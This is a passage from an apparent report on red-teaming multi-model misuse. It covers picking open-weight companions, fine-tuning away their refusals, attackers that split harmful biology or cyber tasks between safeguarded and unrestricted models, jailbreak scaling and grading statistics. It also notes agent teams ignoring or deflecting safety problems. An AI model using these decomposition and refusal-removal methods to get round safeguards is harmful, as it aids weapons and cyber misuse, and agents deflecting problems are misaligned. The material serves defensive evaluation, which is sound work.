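The best unrestricted companion will usually be an open-weight model, and these are now not far behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

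A companion only three months behind isn't as weak as Llama 2 70B was. It may do much of the harmful task alone and gain little from a safeguarded model, as with Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 on the hard biology questions. Better open-weight models can therefore reduce the uplift from combining models while making attackers more dangerous overall.

The gap also varies by field, so the best companion for a cybersecurity test may not be the best for biology. An average benchmark score is useful for drawing up a list of candidates but not for choosing among them.

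Open-weight models also comply with harmful requests more often than closed ones. In tests that Scale AI published in November 2026, the leading open-weight model complied with 44% of 1,849 cybersecurity prompts, while every closed frontier model complied with fewer than 16%. But a red team that used this open-weight model unchanged would still have a finisher that often failed to comply. These failures can hide a dangerous combination, as they may have done with Llama 2 13B in the flawed-code experiment.

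### Removing the companion's safeguards

An attacker can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, so a red team should test open-weight companions after adversarial fine-tuning, or further training of the kind an attacker might do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers did this to the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it.

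The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in a coding environment. The training was meant to add skill as well as remove refusals.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

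The study is a good model for preparing a companion, but its "worst case" covers only gpt-oss by itself. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 and didn't test what an attacker could do with both. They found that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but a weak partner can still produce a large uplift, as Llama 2 70B did.

How much training to do depends on the attacker the red team has in mind. The red team should at least remove refusals from every open-weight companion, since that takes little computing power or expertise. Reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used takes much more of both, and makes sense mainly for a test that covers well-funded groups. Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, so the red team should also keep the original version and let the attacker use whichever does better on each part of the task.

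A red team should usually leave the safeguards on closed companion models in place. Attackers get the safeguarded version, so testing with a helpful-only version of a competitor's model would measure capabilities they don't have access to. The exception is when the closed model is standing in for an open-weight model that hasn't been released yet.

### Teams of agents with no attacker

Models can also do harm together when nobody intends it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) examines why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism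 didn't reliably help. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

A misuse test should include the models that would help an attacker most, whereas a test for accidents should include the models and agents that customers will ordinarily run alongside the new one. In the second study, the number of agents and whom they served affected the outcome, so a developer can begin such tests with several copies of its own model.

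### Choosing on a limited budget

A workable rule for misuse tests is to pick one strong candidate for each relevant role, plus the best model expected soon, for a total of at most seven companions and usually fewer. Tests of a closed model need a finisher, a planner, an attack writer, a stronger adviser if one exists and, if the budget allows, a student. For an open-weight model, the most important companion is a stronger adviser. An attack writer adds little because attackers can train the model's refusals away, and the model can itself be the student by learning from the adviser's answers. Tests of either kind of model need a specialised tool if the harmful task requires one.

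A companion model should be strong in the role it will play in the test. Mixtral was slightly better than Mistral 7B at writing flawed code alone but much worse at finishing work that Claude 3 Opus had started, so a developer who chose by solo scores would have picked the wrong model. A short trial in the role can help to avoid this mistake. To choose a finisher, for example, the red team could give several unrestricted models the same completed harmless work and see which most often manages the last step.

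Giving the attacker all the chosen companions at once in the first run also saves money. If this beats the best single model, the red team can remove one companion at a time to see which ones matter. With six companions, that takes six more runs, compared with 63 for testing every possible set. If the full set adds nothing, the red team should still try the most promising pair, because an attacker or a planning model may use a large set badly.

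The list includes the model expected soon because a new model will stay in use for months while its possible companions improve. Until that companion exists, the red team needs a substitute, and it can use the lag figures to estimate how capable the substitute should be. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the best one available three months after a release will be about as good as the best closed models were three to four months before the release. A leading developer may well have a model of about that strength, along with a helpful-only version made for its own capability tests. On general benchmarks, where the gap is about three months, the substitute would have to be roughly as good as the new model.

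This assumes that the gap stays the same and that the developer's older model was near the frontier. The substitute may also have different strengths from the open-weight model that is later released. Two models from the same developer may fail on the same parts of a task, in which case the test would underestimate what an outside model could add. The developer should repeat the test with the open-weight model once it is available.

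## How should a red team design an adversary that uses several models?

Once a red team has chosen its companion models, it has to decide how the simulated attacker will use them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) explains that cybersecurity teams often copy the methods of a particular kind of attacker, a practice called adversary emulation. A red team testing several models also has to decide what kind of attacker to copy, because a novice and a well-funded group would use the same models very differently.

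### Five adversaries

The table lists five adversaries, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Adversary | What it tests | Main cost | What a failure to cause harm proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split chosen by a person | Whether one obvious division of labour works | A specialist's time and a few model calls per task | That this split doesn't work with these models |
| Automated split | Whether a model can divide the task for an attacker who can't | A few more calls per task | That the planning model found no useful split at its first attempt |
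| Adaptive agent | Whether trial and error finds a way | Dozens or hundreds of calls per task | That this agent found no way within its budget |
| Trained coordinator | Whether practice at directing models makes them more dangerous | Many practice runs, plus training | That this training, on these practice tasks, wasn't enough |
| People working with several models | What people of a given skill can achieve | Wages, and days or weeks of work | That such people rarely succeed in the time allowed |

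Jones and colleagues tested only the fixed and automated splits, but they expected two other adversaries to do more harm. One is a weak model that works as an agent and calls the strong model repeatedly. The other is a weak model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit the strong one.

It makes sense to start with the adversary that takes the fewest resources to build and run, because if it succeeds, the red team knows the combination is dangerous. A failure is much weaker evidence that the combination is safe. Even if an adversary fails all 50 tasks in a test, its true success rate could be about 6%, since an adversary with that rate would fail all 50 in about one of every 20 such tests.

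The adversary may also have failed because it doesn't work at all. *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena in which attacking models face defending ones. With the weakest defence, the same attacker never succeeded against one target but succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against another. Without the second target, the zero could have meant either that the first target was safe or that the attacker was useless. A red team can check for this by running its adversary on an older pair of models that it knows to be dangerous together. The adversary's failure on the new models is evidence that they are safe only if it succeeds on the old ones.

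### Agents that learn from each reply

An adaptive agent reads each result, notices when the stronger model has refused or made a mistake, and tries something else. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in a related task. An OpenAI model without refusal training tried to trick a GPT-5-series model into breaking its developer's instructions. It succeeded more often when it saw each reply before writing its next attempt than when it made the same number of separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. The experiment had only one target at a time, but adapting should also help an agent that divides work among several models.

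A red team should divide a large budget into several fresh attempts rather than spend it on one very long attempt. XBOW, a company whose AI agents test websites for security flaws, stops each agent after 80 steps and starts a new one. According to XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys*, the new agent does better for the same money than the old one would if it continued, because it doesn't start with the old one's false assumptions.

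### Trained coordinators

A coordinator can be much smaller than the models it directs. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes each subtask in plain language, picks a larger model to do it, and decides which earlier answers that model sees. The coordinator in *TRINITY* (2025) has fewer than 20,000 trainable parameters on top of a small language model. It set a record on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and also worked on kinds of tasks it was not trained on.

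Attackers with modest budgets could probably train coordinators this small, but training one requires an automatic way to recognise success, which most laboratory work lacks. A red team can also try an ordinary model with a fixed prompt as the coordinator, as *GVS5H* (2026) did for programming tasks.

Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker, GPT-Red, on a far larger scale, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It found more working attacks than human red-teamers and succeeded against models that were not used in its training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale: trained attackers beat an untrained 8-billion-parameter model on goals outside their training. None of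 these systems learned to split harmful tasks among models. The closest example is the small model that Brown and colleagues trained to write sub-questions.

Training can also make an adversary's failure harder to interpret. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that rewarding only success pushes an attacker towards variations on what worked before. After 12 rounds against a target that never changed, the attacks had kept about 50% of their original variety, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. A trained adversary may therefore fail because it has stopped trying the approach that would have worked. A reward for variety is an unreliable remedy because it made training unstable in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* and ruined some runs. A red team that trains a coordinator should also run an untrained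 agent on the same tasks.

### What willing models add to each other

Most evidence on coordination comes from harmless or defensive work, where every model is willing to do every part of the task. It shows how much models gain from each other's skills, but not what an attacker gains by getting around refusals.

XBOW used two models within a single attempt to exploit a security flaw. At each step, the system picked one of the two at random, and each model treated the other's earlier messages as its own. The number of calls was the same as with one model. The table shows the share of challenges solved in at least one of two attempts.

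| Two attempts at each challenge | Solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro both times | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 both times | 57.5% |
| One attempt with each model | 57.2% |
| Both models taking turns, both times | 68.8% |

Two models taking turns within an attempt solved 11 points more than the better model did alone. Running each model once added nothing, so the gain came from mixing them. XBOW suggests that a challenge may need five good ideas, and that one model is likely to have three of them and the other two. The gain was largest for models that solved different challenges. Two models from the same developer did no better than their average, and a very weak partner could make the pair worse than the stronger model alone. These are a company's results on its own benchmark, and the 11 points come from the pair with the largest gain out of several, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

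A newer single model soon outperformed the pair. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 solved 79% of XBOW's benchmark challenges, compared with 55% for a Claude and Gemini pair. A red team should therefore include the newest single models in its comparison. GPT-5 might have done even better with a partner, but XBOW compared it only with the older pair.

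Other mixtures have failed to beat a single model. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and another model merges their answers into one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture of six models with six answers from the best of them, which a different model then merged. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, the mixture scored 59.1 and the repeated answers scored 65.7. Li and colleagues then built a test to suit mixtures, in which each of three specialised models was best at one part. Only two mixtures scored higher than the single-model approach, by less than half a point.

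The two experiments' results probably differ because of what each model contributed. In XBOW's system, a good idea from either model could advance the search, while in the mixture, complete answers from weaker models lowered the quality of the material to be merged. An adversary should therefore give each model the steps it does best rather than simply merge their answers. Experiments in which every model is willing to help cannot produce gains like those in the flawed-code experiment, where one model supplied skill and the other compliance.

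### Equal budgets and equal tools

A team of models usually makes more calls and writes more text than one model, which alone can raise its success rate. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team on multi-step questions. The single agent and each team had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The single agent came first or was statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any useful reasoning.

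They also give a theoretical reason. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that the members of a team pass on. If the team produces $M$ from $C$ alone, then $M$ can't contain more information about $Y$ than $C$ does:

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

Here, $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. A team therefore can't beat a single agent that makes perfect use of $C$. But real models overlook things, especially in long or cluttered material, and a team may match a single agent in those cases.

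The teams in this study were copies of the same model. A different model can bring knowledge that isn't in $C$, and the inequality doesn't account for refusals either. The result therefore doesn't prove that combinations are useless, but it does show how a red team could mistake extra effort for combination uplift. *GVS5H* doesn't settle whether any uplift comes from the combination or the extra effort, because its coordinator uses more tokens than a single call and it didn't attempt an equal-token comparison.

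Tokens are a poor shared unit for an attacker's budget when the attacker runs one model on their own hardware and pays for each request to the other. Money and time are closer to what limits a real attacker. Calls to a safeguarded model also need their own limit, since each suspicious request gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. Red teams should report success at several budgets, because a pair of models that fails with ten calls might succeed with 100.

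The single model should have the same tools as the combination. OpenAI found in its tests that GPT-5 was about as good as the older o3 at hacking exercises. But according to de Moor and Ziegler, GPT-5 did far better than earlier models in XBOW's system, which supplies specialised tools and a central coordinator. If a red team built such a system only for the combination, it would count the benefit of the tools as uplift from combining models.

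Shared workspaces can have the same effect. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found many flaws that independently assigned agents had missed. If the models in a combination can exchange notes, the baseline should include a team of copies of the best single model that can also exchange notes.

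### Jailbreaks in the comparison

A good jailbreak of the strong model alone can eliminate a combination's apparent uplift, so the red team has to compare the combination with serious attempts to jailbreak the strong model, using the same budget for both.

How well these attempts work depends on which model writes them. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 harmful requests. They first removed the attackers' safeguards so that the attackers' own refusals couldn't affect the results. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

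They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the typical success rate $p$ across their targets follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

For an attacker that scores 60% and a target that scores 80%, $\delta$ is about −0.98 and the predicted success rate is 8%. The predicted rate is 71% if the scores are swapped and 31% if they are equal.

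The formula is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted attackers much more capable than themselves, so strong safety training can outweigh the capability gap. Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of attacking skill, particularly for models trained to attack. The broad pattern still holds for recent models, though. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable models were better attackers against Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

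A new frontier model will often be more capable than every open-weight model available to write jailbreaks for it. Jailbreaks may therefore look weak on release day compared with decomposition, but they can become more effective as open-weight models improve. The red team can estimate how the comparison might change by repeating the jailbreak attempts with a helpful-only version of the developer's best model. Decomposition may depend less on the capability gap between the models, because the planner doesn't have to persuade the stronger model to do anything it would refuse, but Panfilov and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

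They also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as targets improve. They use a crude measure of human ability, an exam score of 89.8%, and acknowledge that people carry discoveries from one attack to the next in ways their automated attacks don't. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely only on people to attempt the jailbreaks.

Under the threat model from Jones and colleagues, an attack already counts as a combination if a companion model writes the jailbreak. A useful report therefore gives separate success rates for the best single model with jailbreaks that need no companion, for jailbreaks that a companion writes, and for decomposition. More robust refusals would reduce only the first two rates.

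### Practice tasks before scored tasks

If a red team tries many strategies and reports the best one, the reported score will be partly due to luck. Suppose it tests 20 ways of combining models on 50 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 30%. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 42% on average. If the best single model also has a true success rate of 30%, and the team tries only one way of using it, the report will overstate the uplift from combining models by about 12 percentage points on average.

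The red team should develop its strategies on practice tasks, choose one for the combination and one for each single model, and then score them on new tasks. It should try about as many strategies for the best single model as for the combination. An adaptive agent can change course during a scored task, but its instructions, tools, models and budget should stay the same. Keeping these fixed also suits the automated attacker that Jones and colleagues describe, which can't adjust its strategy once it is running.

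The practice tasks have to resemble the scored tasks without revealing their answers. If the practice tasks are much easier, the red team may choose a strategy that fails on the scored tasks and so underestimate the danger.

### Removing one model at a time

When a combination causes harm, the red team should remove each model in turn, including the model under test, and run the adversary again with the same total budget. This shows whether the model under test contributed.

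After removing a model, the red team must let the adversary adapt, which may mean retraining a trained coordinator. Otherwise, an adversary instructed to send every programming question to the removed model will fail even if another model could have answered. The red team should also remove models that do similar work as a group, since removing only one may change nothing if another can replace it.

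### People with several models

Unlike automated adversaries, people may not recognise a good answer or know what to ask next. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. In the AI condition, participants could use several models as they liked, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and in the control condition they had only the internet. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between the two conditions, while the other 47, who could program, each worked in one.

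The researchers offered several models partly because Jones and colleagues had shown that attackers might combine them. The adjusted share of correct answers was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, a factor of about 3.4. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of those shares. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores, although on these tests the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30.

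On most tests, models alone did better than novices with models. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. People therefore aren't always the strongest adversary, even though they cost the most, and a test with novices can underestimate what the same models could do under an automated adversary.

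Using several models can also confuse people. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. One participant found that Claude and Gemini disagreed on a virology question and had to search elsewhere to settle it. A second model's answer can help a novice catch a mistake, but it can also lead a novice to abandon a correct answer, so adding models could reduce novices' success.

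Zhang and colleagues can't tell which of these effects was larger, because no group had only one model. Let $I$, $O$ and $S$ be the success rates of people with the internet only, with one model as well, and with several models. Then

$$S - I = (O - I) + (S - O)$$

The study measured $S - I$, but the effect of combining models is $S - O$, which could be most of that gain, zero or negative.

### The laboratory trial

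*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned them to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used low-risk materials in five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus.

In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the AI group was an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps, which suggests that the models helped somewhat. But the gain was much smaller than in the study by Zhang and colleagues, probably because laboratory work depends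 on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This trial can't isolate the effect of combining models either. Its AI group could switch among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or use them at the same time. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. The researchers had arranged for the models to run without their safety filters, so participants had less reason to switch models to get around a refusal. Both studies used models from 2025, and much more capable ones are now available.

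### A trial with three groups

A trial to measure how much people gain from combining models would randomly assign participants to the internet only, the internet with one model, or the internet with several models. The difference between the last two groups estimates $S - O$. All three groups should have the same time and basic training, and both AI groups should have the same tools and the same total message allowance. Otherwise, a research tool that comes with only one company's model, such as the one in the study by Zhang and colleagues, would give the group with several models an advantage unrelated to combining them.

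The researchers should run a pilot with other novices to choose the single model, because the model that scores best alone may not be the one that novices use best. The group with several models should have that model and at least one unrestricted model. Closed models should keep their public safeguards. If the tasks are harmless stand-ins that no model refuses, the trial will measure only how the models' skills combine, and the researchers will need another way to test the effect of refusals.

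Such a trial would need many participants. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = 8.6 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

people. Hong and colleagues planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which takes about 75 people per group. Adding a second model would probably make less difference than adding the first. If one model brought novices to 17% and several brought them to 25%, each group would need about 440 people, or more than 1,300 in all. In a laboratory, that would be extremely expensive.

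Shorter written or computer tasks are more practical because each person can attempt many of them and alternate between conditions. The order of conditions should be random, since people may carry what they learned with several models into tasks where they have only one. Recording intermediate steps also helps when few people finish. Hong and colleagues expected far more participants to complete the core tasks than did, and they estimate that, at the completion rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

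Their procedures are still a good template. They registered the main outcome before the trial began. To reduce bias, they finished the analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, and staff scored samples from both groups in mixed batches. Graders in a trial of model combinations should also not know which group an answer came from, because they could easily favour the longer, more polished answers that people may submit after consulting several models.

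## What makes the results hard to trust?

Even after a red team has chosen which models to combine with the frontier model and built its adversary, it still has more combinations than it can test. Many of the differences between combinations are also smaller than the measurement error.

### Too many combinations

With 12 companions and 4 strategies, there are 48 ways to combine the model under test with one companion. Twelve companions also form 66 pairs, so letting the attacker use two at once adds 264 combinations. To test all 312 combinations on 200 tasks each, the red team would have to run 62,400 attempts, and an adaptive agent may make a hundred model calls in each. Even a shortlist of seven companions gives 112 combinations.

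The usual remedy is for the red team to screen every combination on a few tasks and use the rest of its budget on those that did best. But a short screen can easily discard the most dangerous combination. Suppose 47 of the 48 pairings succeed on 10% of tasks and one succeeds on 20%. If the red team tries each on 20 tasks and keeps the top five, the most dangerous pairing has only about an even chance of being kept. With 50 tasks each, the chance rises to about three in four. It is safer to drop only the worse half after the first 20 tasks and narrow down the rest in later rounds. That first cut loses the dangerous pairing about one time in eight.

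Testers can reduce the number of estimates from 48 to 15 by estimating one average effect for each companion and one for each strategy. This works only if a companion that does well with one strategy does well with all of them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, averages would have hidden that Mistral 7B was the better partner for Claude 3 Opus on flawed code, while Mixtral was better on hacking scripts. The strategy also differed between these two tasks.

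Screening the model under test with one companion model at a time can also miss a danger that needs two. An attacker may fail when pairing the model with only a planner that can't do the harmful part, or only a finisher that can't plan, but succeed when using all three. This is another reason to give the attacker the full set of companions in one run.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The formula for the number of people in a three-group trial also works for tasks. The usual settings are a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called the test's *power*. With these settings, the multiplier is 7.85 instead of 8.6, and telling a success rate of 10% from one of 20% takes

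$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

tasks per condition. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680. With only 50 tasks per condition, a rate of 10% would have to rise to about 32% before the red team had an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Running the single model and the combination on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If the combination solves every task that the single model solves, and some others, about 80 tasks are enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one. If the two succeed on unrelated tasks, pairing doesn't reduce the number, and the red team still needs about 200. Most real comparisons will fall in between.

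These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but test writers often produce several versions of one problem. Standard errors that account for this dependence can be more than three times as large as the simple ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing evaluation results. If the standard error triples, 200 tasks provide only about as much information as 22 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A gain reported as two standard errors would then be only about one. Treating each group of related tasks as a single unit corrects the problem, though the results will appear less precise.

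### Fifty questions, five times each

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't make up for having few questions. Suppose a test has $K$ questions and runs each one $R$ times, and the attacker has probability $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right. The standard error of the average score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{K} + \frac{\operatorname{mean}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{KR}}$$

Repeating the runs reduces only the second term. The first term comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

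Brown and colleagues ran their 50 biology questions five times each. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points if every attempt has an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly, but about 7 if the attacker always gets the same questions right. Models tend to be fairly consistent on multiple-choice questions, so the standard error is probably closer to 7. Part of this error cancels when comparing two attacks on the same questions, but all of it applies when estimating how well an attack would do on dangerous biology questions in general.

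Spreading the same 250 runs over 250 different questions would reduce the error to about 3 points in either case, but suitable questions are hard to find. Only about 1% of the candidate questions passed the filters for that benchmark, so finding even 200 suitable ones would take roughly 19,000 candidates.

### The luckiest of 48

Suppose all 48 pairings are equally dangerous and the red team measures each with a standard error of 3 points, which is roughly what 200 tasks give when the success rate is 20%. The largest of 48 random errors is about 2.23 standard errors on average. The winning pairing will therefore look

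$$2.23 \times 3 \approx 6.7$$

points better than it is. With all 312 combinations, the figure is nearly 9 points.

Significance tests have a similar problem. If none of the 48 pairings differs from the best single model, testing each at the 5% level will still produce two or three significant differences on average, about half of them in the direction of uplift. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of a pre-release Amazon model, used it when comparing people's attack plans on many measures. To count as material, a gain also had to cover at least 10% of the measure's range and appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they revised old ones.

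Strict rules like these prevent false alarms but make real dangers easier to miss. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 tasks per pairing without the correction, and about 425 with the correction for 48 comparisons. It takes less testing to choose the best pairing on one set of tasks and then compare it with the best single model on 200 new ones. The second test involves only one comparison, so it needs no correction.

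The screen's winner will usually score lower in the retest. A drop from 27% to 20% is about what luck alone would produce, and the 20% is the figure to report. The Amazon study distinguishes preliminary signals from confirmed findings, and a red team should too. But a promising result from the screen is still a good reason to finish the retest before release.

### Checking the grader

The red team also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. It can test a program by running it in a sealed environment, but it can't try out instructions for a weapon, so it relies on experts or a language model to grade them.

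Kaunismaa and colleagues did more than most to check their grader, a language model that compared answers about chemical weapons part by part. They paid experts to judge which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more useful to a novice. The pairs covered four of their eight tasks, and the judging took about a week and cost $20,545.50, or about $171 a pair. The table compares the experts' judgements with those of the language model, a count of technical keywords, and a rule that prefers the longer answer.

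| Grading method | Agreed with experts | Correlation with strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Part-by-part comparison | 88% | 0.54 |
| Keyword count | 75% | 0.32 |
| Longer answer wins | 72% | 0.43 |

Counting keywords was hardly better than measuring length, and it was worse at reflecting how strongly the experts preferred one answer. The part-by-part comparison did clearly better. However, the 88% may not fully carry over to the main experiments, because there the grader compared each answer with a fixed set of reference answers, while in this check it compared the two answers directly.

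The researchers also had another model plant mistakes in good answers. The part-by-part grader lowered the score for 50.9% of these mistakes, and the keyword count lowered it for 10.5%. The part-by-part grader missed more than a quarter of even the most obvious mistakes. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so a grader like this can help rank answers but isn't a reliable test of whether one would work.

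The grader is also less reliable when the answers it compares are similar. When the researchers repeated the grading of answers from a weak and a strong model, 76% of the grader's points agreed from one run to the next, but only 60% did when both answers came from the same model. This matters to a red team comparing two combinations that share a model, because their answers may well be this similar.

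### Why a biased grader can create uplift

Suppose a grader passes a share $s$ of the answers that would work and a share $f$ of those that wouldn't. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every condition, grading errors shrink the differences between conditions but don't create any. They can create a false difference when the grader passes bad answers from one condition more often than from another. Suppose a single model and a combination both succeed 10% of the time, and the grader passes 90% of working answers from either. If it also passes 5% of the single model's bad answers and 15% of the combination's, the measured rates are 13.5% and 22.5%, a nine-point uplift due entirely to grading errors.

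A comparison between models could easily mislead when one model's style influences the scoring. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their grading methods on harmless, expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal. One method counted keywords drawn from answers written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82% of the keywords, while the journal's own procedures contained about 40%, no more than Llama 3.3 70B's answers. Grading the answers part by part instead gave the journal 4.6 points out of 8, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8. The researchers caution that the test probably exaggerates how poor keyword lists are, because it used research-level problems, on which models do badly. But a red team that used such a list to compare advisers could choose the one whose vocabulary most resembled the list.

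Length can have the same effect. On one task, the researchers calculated that if training had only doubled the length of Llama's answers to match Claude's, it could have appeared to close 44% of the gap between them, more than the 38.8% measured in their main experiment. To control for this, they steered answers towards about 6,200 characters and discarded those more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. A red team testing combinations needs a similar control, because text that has passed through two models is often longer.

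The best general remedy is to have experts grade a random sample of answers from every condition, without knowing which condition each came from. The red team can then estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each and recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the invented example, this gives 10% for both conditions. The final margin of error should include the errors in the estimates of $s$ and $f$.

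Experts disagree too. In the Amazon study, two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Another expert joined when two ratings differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 points on a percentage scale. This procedure is sensible but too expensive for 62,400 attempts.

### When an attack fails

A combination may fail because the models can't do the task or because the red team used them badly. When Kaunismaa and colleagues tried to collect training data from a Claude system with strong filters, it refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that the filters prevented the attack. But with a different set of harmless questions, the student model recovered 49.0% of the performance gap.

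The finding that GPT-5 added nothing to Qwen3-235B on the hard biology questions is uncertain for the same reason. Brown and colleagues spent less time tuning the attack for the larger open-weight models, and say it could probably score higher with them. In their main experiment, the improved attack scored 5 points more than the original against GPT-5 and 17 points more against o3.

A small test can also miss real uplift. To claim that combining models adds less than five percentage points, a developer has to design the test to rule out a gain that large. If both conditions have a true success rate of 20%, the test needs about 790 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point gain, or fewer if the two conditions tend to succeed on the same tasks. The developer should also set the five-point limit before running the test, so that it can't choose a limit to fit the results.

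Even a large test supports a conclusion only about the kind of attacker it simulated. Zhang proposes that developers describe that attacker before testing by specifying six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

A failed attack supports a limited claim, for example that a novice with a few thousand dollars and a month didn't succeed with these models. This is less reassuring than calling the model safe, but a developer can defend it. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

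### Unrestricted versions as an upper bound

A developer can narrow down the reasons for a failure by repeating the attack with an unrestricted version of its model. Let $n$ be the model under test, $n^*$ the same model without refusals or filters, and $w$ a companion. If removing the safeguards took away no ability, then an ideal attacker could do at least as well with $n^*$ as with $n$:

$$V(\{n, w\}) \le V(\{n^*, w\})$$

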